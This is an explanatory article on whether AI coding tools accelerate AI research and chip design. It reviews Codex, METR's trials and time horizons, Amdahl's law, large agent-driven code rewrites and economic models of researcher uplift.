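# Does Automating Code Speed Up AI Progress and Chip Design?

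## What is the argument that automating code speeds up AI?

People who develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend much of their time writing software, and since 2021 AI systems have also been able to write useful software. This could create a feedback loop in which an AI system helps its developers build a better one, which then helps them more. Some forecasters expect this loop to make AI progress much faster. Some add a second loop, in which AI helps engineers design the chips that AI runs on. Sceptics mostly accept that AI can write code, but doubt that it will have these effects. Programming may not be what limits research, and better programs may not make up for a shortage of chips, which are slow to design, manufacture and install.

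### How developers build AI

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts repeatedly until the network predicts its training data, such as text, images or program code, well. This process, called training, takes compute, which is computing power from specialised chips in data centres. Developers also use compute to run models and carry out research experiments. Training also takes a good deal of ordinary software to clean the data, describe the network and spread the work over thousands of chips. Researchers need experiments because theory is a poor guide to which changes will improve a network. A researcher writes code to try an idea on a small scale, waits for the chips to run it, reads the result and usually tries something else. The few ideas that work go into the next large training run.

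Code models are used at the step where the researcher writes the code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021) had noticed that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write simple programs without being trained to. They trained models of the same family on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and called the result Codex. They tested it on 164 small problems, which they wrote by hand because solutions to well-known problems were already on GitHub and so might be in the training data. Automatic tests checked whether each program gave the right answers. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Given 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2% at least once. The problems were modest ones, such as adding up the odd numbers in even positions in a list, which Codex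 got right about one time in six.

A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool launched in the summer of 2021 that suggested the next line or function as a programmer typed. In its announcement that August, OpenAI (2021) wrote that programmers break a problem into simpler ones and match those to existing code, and that Codex was best at the matching. OpenAI gave no figure there for how much faster programmers worked. In *OpenAI's Codex turns written language into computer code* (2021), the news site Axios quoted OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who presented Codex as a way to let more people into programming, which is different from making expert programmers faster.

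Over the next five years the tools went from completing lines of code to carrying out whole jobs. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human direction, and in May 2025 OpenAI reused the name Codex for one. The best-known measure of this change is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The Berkeley research group METR publishes it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has an error range of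 5 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

Later models have gone well past that point on at least some work. According to Anthropic, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, one of the company's engineers asked its model Claude Fable 5.2 to write a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model directed more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and the system they produced starts up on a laptop.

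METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, and METR compares the human times to those of a new hire who does not know the project. A time horizon as long as a working day therefore does not mean that AI can take over a day's work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, that the tasks it can handle there are far shorter than the benchmark suggests. Research is messy in the same way as this internal work, so the difference matters to the argument that automating code speeds up AI.

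### The chain of links

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI speeds up coding. An engineer with a code model or an agent finishes a program sooner.
2. Faster coding speeds up research, because researchers need programs to run their experiments.
3. Faster research yields better AI: more capable models, or equally capable ones that need less compute.
4. The same tools speed up chip design. Engineers specify a chip's circuits in hardware description code, which is text in a language such as Verilog, and a model that writes Python can learn to write Verilog.
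5. Better chips yield more compute for training models and for running experiments.
6. The loop repeats, as the better models and the added compute go into the next round of coding, research and chip design.

This chain contains two loops that run at very different speeds. The software loop goes from coding to research to better AI and back to coding. It needs no new equipment, so a laboratory can start using a better model to develop the next one the day it is ready. The hardware loop goes from AI tools to chip design to new chips to more compute. It is slower because after tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, somebody still has to manufacture the chips, test them and install them in a data centre with enough electricity.

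People debated the hardware loop in 2021, when Google's engineers reported that a learning system had done floorplanning (deciding where the large blocks of a chip go on its surface) for the company's AI chips. One early guess was that better layouts might add 10% to the computing power a dollar buys in the first year, 5% the next, and less after that as the easy gains ran out. On that view, saving design time would also matter little, because production was the slower step. People who worked on chips were more interested in the time saved, because layout software can run for a week before a designer learns whether a change has helped.

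Writers on the subject call the whole process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. In its full form, the process needs no human work. The argument from code differs from the older argument it developed from mainly in that none of the six links requires this full form.

### From Good's machine to Copilot

The older argument comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make",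 provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

The argument rests mainly on Good's definition of the machine. A machine that is by definition better than people at everything cannot get stuck waiting for a person to do the part it is bad at. Good also assumed that the difficulty of designing each better machine would not rise enough to cancel the gain. The argument does not cover the years before such a machine exists, but Good did consider them. He wrote that until then the best intellectual feats would probably come from people and machines in very close partnership, with the machine supplying speed and accuracy in routine calculation and the person supplying imagination. He expected the feats of such partnerships to attract large grants for further development by about 1980, which would also create a feedback loop, but through funding.

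The debate over Codex moved the start of the explosion earlier, into that period of partnership. *The Codex Skeptic FAQ*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, answered programmers who thought that code models would not affect their jobs. It mainly argued that these models would raise programmers' output, including that of the engineers who build the models, long before they replaced any programmers. Forecasts of AI progress should therefore include this shorter feedback loop. In response to the complaint that Codex did not help with hard thinking, the post argued that much of a large code base is "glue code" connecting existing parts, and that engineers do a lot of their thinking by trying things out in code.

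Pressed by readers, the writer said that talented engineers were not coding much faster yet, and that the cycle of cleaning data, running a training job and changing the network might go "a tiny bit faster". One reader argued that if Codex made programmers hugely more productive, this would be a sign that full automation of coding was near, but mostly because it would show how good such models can become. The extra productivity of OpenAI's own programmers would be only a minor cause. A better drug for concentration would also help programmers, and nobody would call it a step towards automating them. So progress in AI coding can be strong evidence that powerful AI is coming even if the feedback loop contributes next to nothing. Such progress is easily mistaken for evidence of the feedback loop, and a good deal of later writing has blurred the distinction.

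The same writer developed the idea in 2022 in *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*. People had been arguing over whether an AI could improve itself without human help. The post proposed to look instead at the humans and the AI together as the thing that improves, and in particular at one company's staff using the current version of Copilot to build the next. A system this small has two properties that matter. Its output is close to its own input, so it can gather pace without waiting for the rest of the economy, and it can do so in private. (The hardware loop has neither property, since it depends on factories and suppliers that no AI laboratory controls.)

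Suppose that Copilot correctly completes 1% of all lines, and that this makes developers 1% more productive. The next version then arrives slightly sooner and completes perhaps 2%, which brings the following version sooner still. A reader objected that this works only if each version takes less than 1% more work to build than the last. If each takes 5% more work while the tools add 1% to speed, each version takes about 4% longer to arrive than the one before, so progress slows even though the tools help. The writer replied that more users would supply more data and that success would draw in more researchers. Both are plausible, but neither shows how large the effect would be.

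The post also gave two reasons why code models might stall. First, GitHub held only about 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of Python once duplicates were removed, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Second, errors build up. A model that gets each line right 99% of the time will write a faultless 100-line program in 37% of attempts, and a faultless 500-line program in fewer than 1%. The post credited the researcher Jared Kaplan with both points and with a likely way round the second, which was to keep correcting bad code until it works, as human programmers do. Coding agents now do this, and an operating system written over eight days is fairly good evidence that the build-up of errors was a limit on the tools of 2022, not on code models in general.

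Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, from the GPT-4 era, gives a general statement of the gradual version of Good's argument. Researchers hand a small part of their work to today's models, which makes the next generation a little easier to build. That generation can take over more of the work, and so on until nothing is left for people to do. The post considers the objection that compilers and search engines also made programmers more productive without setting off an explosion. It replies that the gains from AI could be larger, reach more kinds of work and keep growing with each generation of models. The argument from code depends on that reply, because a tool must keep spreading to new tasks to speed up progress repeatedly, rather than just once by a fixed amount on one task.

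### The objection from Amdahl's law

Chen and colleagues had already raised the main objection in their paper on Codex, which is that engineers spend part of their day conferring with colleagues, writing design specifications and upgrading old systems. Even with a perfectly accurate code model, people would still have to describe precisely what they want and check what they get. On AI research, Chen and colleagues said only that Codex might speed up some machine learning development, mainly by producing routine code similar to what it had seen in training.

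Amdahl's law turns this objection into arithmetic. The computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward the reasoning behind it in 1967, to show how little a computer gains from extra processors when part of a calculation has to run step by step. It applies to any job of which only a part gets faster. Let *p* be the share of the working time that coding takes, and let *s* be the factor by which AI speeds coding up. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes *p*/*s* for the coding and 1 − *p* for everything else, so the speedup of the whole job is

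$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose coding takes up half the time a job takes. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the whole job goes 1.33 times as fast. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the job goes 1.82 times as fast. Even if coding were instant, the job would only go twice as fast. Most of the benefit therefore comes from early improvements in coding speed, and later ones add little.

A reader of *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* made this objection and concluded from it that, if a mediocre AI already helps a bit, progress looks more like ordinary economic growth, in which more resources bring more output, than like Good's picture of a threshold followed by an explosion. Another reader replied that a period of modest help would also come before a threshold. That seems right, so modest help alone is not evidence for one picture over the other.

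Amdahl's law is beyond dispute, but using it here assumes that *p* stays fixed, and there are reasons to expect it to change. AI may learn the parts of the job besides writing code. In the Copilot post's first example of useful help, a researcher is stuck on the design of a network, and a model points to an old paper with a trick that solves the problem. Researchers may also choose projects that need more code once code is easier to produce. Either change would make the true gain larger than the formula gives. But the gain could also be smaller. Chen and colleagues warned that sloppy generated code could create an illusion of efficiency, with the time saved in writing spent again on review and testing. That would increase the part of the job that AI does not speed up.

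### Three speedups

The phrase "AI makes us five times faster" causes much of the confusion in this debate because it can refer to at least three quantities. The coding speedup is how many times more code a person produces per hour of coding with AI than without it. The researcher speedup, which many writers call "uplift", is how many times more useful research one person produces with AI, across all their tasks. The overall research speedup is how many times faster a laboratory's research advances because of AI, given the compute it has.

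A hypothetical example shows how much the speedups in coding, a researcher's own work and overall research can differ. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researcher spends six weeks waiting for the laboratory's chips to finish experiments, two weeks coding, and two weeks reading, planning and interpreting results. Now AI makes coding five times faster. Coding takes 0.4 weeks instead of two, so the researcher's own work takes 2.4 weeks instead of four, a researcher speedup of 1.67. The whole project takes 8.4 weeks instead of ten. If the laboratory's other projects look the same, its overall research speedup is 1.19, so making coding five times faster makes its research only 19% faster.

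The researcher could begin a second project while waiting for the first. This helps if the laboratory has spare chips, but otherwise it only lengthens the queue. The researcher could also use some of the saved time to check each experiment before running it. If fewer experiments wasted compute as a result, the laboratory would gain more than 19% from the same chips.

The number of lines of code written is also a poor guide to the two broader speedups because some of the most valuable changes to neural networks took very little code. For example, the shortcut connections that made very deep networks trainable take only a few lines. The hard part was knowing which lines to write, and faster coding helps with that only by letting researchers try more candidates.

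The difficulty shows up in a figure from Anthropic, which reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged (added to the company's shared code) eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This measures code per day, not per hour of coding, so it is not quite a coding speedup either, and long-winded code would inflate it. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and uses standard economic models to estimate a researcher speedup of more than 2x from coding agents alone. Kwa says this is a personal view and that others at METR disagree.

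Amdahl's reasoning was also applied in reverse in the discussion of Kwa's note. Suppose a researcher used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Then even an infinitely fast coding tool could at most double the code a well-organised researcher produces. If output at Anthropic really rose eightfold, at least one of these assumptions is false there. Coding may have taken far more than half of researchers' time, the new code may need less thought per line, or much of it may be unnecessary for the research.

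## How much faster do engineers work with AI?

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code was measured without a control group, so nobody knows how much code the same people would have merged without AI. To measure how much AI speeds up coding, researchers have to compare similar work with and without the tools, preferably assigned at random, because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. He, Agarwal and colleagues found in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) that early adopters at one software company had been far more productive than their colleagues before getting any AI tools.

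Some studies report time saved and others report extra output, and the two are easy to mix up. A developer who finishes a task in 50% less time is working twice as fast, but one who produces 50% more output in the same time is working only 1.5 times as fast. Most studies look at whole programming tasks, including testing and corrections, so neither figure is exactly a coding speedup.

### From a toy server to whole companies

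In the best-known early trial, Peng and colleagues (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023) asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript and let a randomly chosen group use GitHub Copilot. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), which means they worked more than twice as fast.

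The experiment favoured Copilot. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that most software work is very different from writing a simple server, and that the model had probably seen many simple servers in its training data. The developers could also see the tests their program had to pass. In a later trial, also on a set task but inside a large company, Paradis and colleagues (2024) found that developers using AI took 21% less time.

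Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. Developers with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. Cui and colleagues also counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that developers submit for review before merging. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva note in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) that other randomised field experiments found no significant change in merged pull requests.

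So the gain was smaller when the work was more like an ordinary job. Even the smaller gains are uncertain, because developers decide how big a pull request is. If AI leads them to split one job into two pull requests, the count doubles without any more work getting done.

### METR's trial of 2025

In July 2025 METR published a trial that avoided this problem and got the opposite result. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were ten years old, with more than a million lines of code.

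Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. The average task took two hours, including corrections after someone else reviewed the work.

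Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw gap was 34%, but random assignment had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' own forecasts to correct for that.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outsiders' predictions were even further off, although METR paid them more for accurate guesses. The 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and the 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer than others, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

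Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Easier work may feel quicker, though the trial did not test this.

Becker and colleagues went through 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

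- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said that AI did worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
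- It lacked the unwritten knowledge about a project that a long-standing contributor has.

Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues stress that such comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence with only 16 people.

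For tasks of the same forecast length, developers produced 47% more lines of code when they could use AI, but took longer to finish. This matters for every study that counts code, because measuring the same work in lines would have shown a large gain.

The trial is good evidence about skilled people using early-2025 tools on code they know well. That is close to a worst case for AI, because the human's advantage is greatest on familiar code. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The gap between felt and measured speed applies more widely. AI companies such as Anthropic poll their own staff about how much faster they work, and the answers could be wrong in the same way.

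### The developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. Ten of them had taken part in the first trial, and 47 were new, many of them from smaller and younger projects. By then, agents such as Claude Code and Codex were in wide use. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for returning and new developers. The last column of the table shows each change in time as a speed, where 1 means that AI makes no difference.

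| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

Both new intervals include zero, so on the raw numbers alone AI might have made no difference. METR also called the data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

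The coin flip can't fix this, because it only applies to the tasks that developers submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four, so all ten take 100 hours by hand and 62 with AI, a saving of 38%. But the developer dreads doing those four by hand and submits only the other six, which take 60 hours by hand and 54 with AI. Even a perfectly run trial would then measure a saving of 10%, or a speedup of 1.11 times instead of the true 1.61.

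The same thing happens with developers. Those who gain a lot from AI give up a lot by agreeing to do half of their tasks without it, so they are less likely to take part. Sceptics give up nothing, because using AI is optional on the tasks where it is allowed. The missing developers are therefore mostly those who expect a lot from AI, and if their expectations are roughly right, the estimated speedup is too low.

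After tasks were randomly assigned, some developers were also less likely to finish the ones they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining tasks make working by hand look faster than it is.

Other problems had less to do with enthusiasm for AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably kept some people away. Developers who used several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

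METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers in early 2026 were likely to gain more from AI than a year before, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much more. That seems right. The refusals don't prove a large speedup either, since many developers in the first trial liked their AI editor enough to keep using it, even though AI had slowed developers down on average.

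### Whole programs in days or weeks

While METR was reconsidering how to time two-hour tasks, a few engineers began giving agents entire programs. Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude converted all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026.

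Much of the work was setting up the process. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language, and tried it on three of the 1,448 files. The first full run went wrong within minutes because the copies of Claude kept interfering with each other's unsaved work. Sumner changed the instructions and started again, with up to 64 copies running at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing copies saw the change but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

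The main test of the new version was Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks and could run unchanged because it is written in a third language. Sumner merged the new code once it passed every test on all platforms, with none skipped or deleted. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the new version since June. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy of Claude Code and found the number of a Bun version that was not yet on general release.

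The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That is roughly 700 working days, about 60 times the 11 days one person spent supervising, though the 11 days exclude the security reviews and repairs that followed. The estimate comes from an interested party, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there. It is also a guess about work that nobody did. METR's developers were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 when they made guesses of this kind, but Sumner would have to be wrong by a factor of about 60 for the gain to disappear.

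Similarly, GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in about 14.5 weeks, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports Toub's estimates that the project took three weeks of Toub's own time and around $120,000 in model usage, and that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

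GitHub advertised this migration as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Toub led the project, but according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new software to other programs, though no human read all of the new code. The team did not have to stop other work. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, merged one after another while GitHub kept releasing new versions.

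These projects show that a very large speedup is possible, but they are a poor guide to the average one. Rewrites suit agents unusually well because the old program specifies what the new one should do, and an agent can check its work against it without asking anybody. Engineer's Codex contrasts this with building a new product, where people often find out what they want only by trial and error. The engineers were also exceptional, and one of them had created the program. Companies that sell coding agents also have an incentive to write about successful rewrites and are unlikely to write about failed ones.

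Neither team would have done the work by hand. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing its crashes one at a time. The port was therefore not worth three years of engineers' time to the people who would have paid for it. Counting it as three years saved overstates what they gained, even if the labour estimate is accurate.

### The average gain, and who checks the code

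The better evidence on averages comes from company-wide records, but it is inconsistent. The title of a November 2026 systematic review, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, describes the literature fairly. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that earlier studies with direct data on who used AI reported increases in merged pull requests ranging from a few percent to more than 60%.

Their own study follows tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft from January to April 2026, when the company introduced two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the effect lasted through the four months. These engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is only the gain over the older tools, and the total effect of AI could be larger.

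A study by He and colleagues examined a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year. Staff could use commercial AI tools without a spending limit. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in the months before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026.

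Not all of that doubling is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own past output and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, and their main estimate for April 2026 is 1.46 times the earlier level. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with coworkers who had not yet started using AI, give an average rise of 14% to 18%, which could be due to chance. The researchers argue that these methods miss an effect that builds up slowly. This is plausible, but the data cannot prove it without random assignment.

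People may game a public target, so He and colleagues looked for signs of that. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, whereas splitting jobs would have made pull requests smaller. New features roughly doubled, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the added code was.

The gain also depended on the age of the code. Using AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain too could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which all the projects were old and large, and suggests that studies disagree partly because of differences in the code people worked on.

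By the end, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, yet output had at most doubled. The share of code that AI writes is therefore nearly useless as a measure of speed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, but that figure doesn't show how much faster its engineers work. However, the data from Microsoft and this company stop in April 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5, the model that Sumner used for Bun. The average gain may well have grown since then.

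At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. AI did more of the reviewing instead, covering 84% of pull requests, up from 19%.

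He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed as a result. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix in the same project than with a new feature. But these measures are coarse and leave out failures that customers notice.

Data from Faros AI, a company that tracks the work of software teams, look worse. By May 2026 its records covered 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to the summary in *Vibe Coding*, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Faros has no comparison group, so some of this may have other causes, such as teams taking on riskier work. But Faros counted incidents, which He and colleagues did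 not, and an incident can take up more of a team's time than AI saved in writing the code.

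## How much does faster coding speed up a researcher?

Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code for the second quarter of 2026, far larger than any of these averages, and some of that code went into building the next model. It is harder to say how much extra research this represents, because Anthropic did not report how fast its researchers now write code or how much of their time coding takes.

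Even the baseline period varies between sources. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives it as 2021–2025 in the introduction and as 2024 further down. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives 2024, and Kwa gives 2021–2024. Using 2024 or 2021–2024 makes no difference, because code per engineer stayed flat over those four years. Including 2025 would raise the baseline, since contributors were already merging 2.5 times as much code as before by the last quarter of that year, so 2024 is the safer reading.

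The figure is also a mean. Anthropic divides all the code by the number of people who contributed any in the previous twelve months, so a few people running dozens of agents could account for much of the rise. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

### From code to research

In a note of July 2026, Kwa tries to get from the amount of code to the amount of research with a production function. This is a rule that takes the quantity of each input and gives the quantity of output. For a farm, the inputs might be land and labour and the output wheat. For a researcher, Kwa uses two inputs: code, and everything else the researcher does, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The most common production function, called Cobb-Douglas, raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

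$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Here *Y* is the amount of research, *q*ₙ the amount of code and *q*ₒ the amount of everything else. The exponent *β* is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If code output rises by a factor of *M* and everything else stays the same, research rises by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. Kwa sets *β* at one half, so eight times the code gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the research. In this model, each doubling of code adds only 41% to research, because the researcher's ideas and plans don't increase with the code.

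The figure of one half for coding's share of researchers' time is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. If the share were 30%, the formula would give a researcher speedup of 1.87 instead of 2.83, and if it were 70%, the speedup would be 4.29. The speedup is below 2 whenever the share is below a third. Kwa is very unsure of the share and writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

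### Why the answer hardly moves at eightfold output

Cobb-Douglas also builds in an assumption about how well code can stand in for other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. When *σ* is below 1, the two inputs are like left and right shoes, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. When it is above 1, they are more like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case where *σ* is exactly 1. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa also uses a general form, called CES (constant elasticity of substitution), that allows any value. If AI makes an hour of coding *g* times as productive, and researchers divide their time in the best possible way, the researcher speedup *U* is

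$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

With *σ* at 0, this is Amdahl's law.

The difficulty is that *g*, the coding speedup, is unknown. But the amount of code depends on both *g* and the hours that people spend coding, and this gives Kwa a way in. If code output rose eightfold, then *g* multiplied by the change in coding time must equal eight. For each value of *σ*, only one coding speedup satisfies both conditions. Some of Kwa's results, all for eightfold output:

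| Elasticity of substitution (*σ*) | Coding speedup (*g*) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When *σ* is 0.5, extra code is not much use on its own, so researchers cut their coding from half their time to about a sixth. To produce eight times the code in a third of the hours, they must be coding 23 times as fast. Most of the benefit comes from spending the saved hours on thinking and planning. When *σ* is 3, code can replace most other work, so researchers code nearly all day. Because they have almost doubled their coding hours, a coding speedup of 4.2 is enough to explain the eightfold output. The two speedups are worth about the same to a researcher, because extra code is much more useful when *σ* is 3.

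They cancel this neatly only because the output figure happens to be close to eight. For values of *σ* near 1, Kwa derives an approximation that can be written as

$$\ln U \approx \beta \ln M + (\sigma-1)\,\beta(1-\beta)\,\ln M\left(\frac{\ln M}{2}-1\right)$$

The first term is the Cobb-Douglas answer, and the second corrects it for other values of *σ*. The correction is zero when ln *M* is 2 (*M* ≈ 7.39). When *M* is 8, the correction's last factor is only 0.04.

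Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, the average daily volume of code per engineer in July to September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level. With *M* at 45, Kwa's formulas give a researcher speedup of 3.7 if *σ* is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1 and 12.2 if it is 2. The estimate now depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody has measured.

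The two figures may not measure the same thing. A rise from eight to 45 in one quarter is far steeper than the earlier trend, which Kwa extended to a little over ten for the end of June. The filing counts code per engineer, whereas the earlier figure was per contributor of any kind. The filing also leaves open whether a "contribution" is a line, an edit or a set of changes, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out.

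### Is the new code worth as much as the old?

AI probably helps more with a throwaway plotting script than with the code that controls an expensive training run, where a mistake can waste weeks of computing. The model so far treats all code the same, so Kwa builds a second version that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. Kwa assumes that the speedup on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, and that neither kind can easily replace the other.

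If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code, eightfold output means that low-stakes coding became 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Researchers then shift their hours towards the slower, high-stakes work, and end up with about 12 times as much low-stakes code and about four times as much high-stakes code. The new code is worth about six times as much as the old code, and the researcher speedup is 2.49. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the range Kwa finds believable, the speedup is between 2.33 and 2.66.

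AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Kwa estimated this effect from METR's 2025 trial, in which ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without. They added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, though with so few people the true factor could be from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing eight by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, and the version with two kinds of code then gives a researcher speedup of 1.84 to 2.08. This correction alone puts Kwa's claim of more than 2x in doubt.

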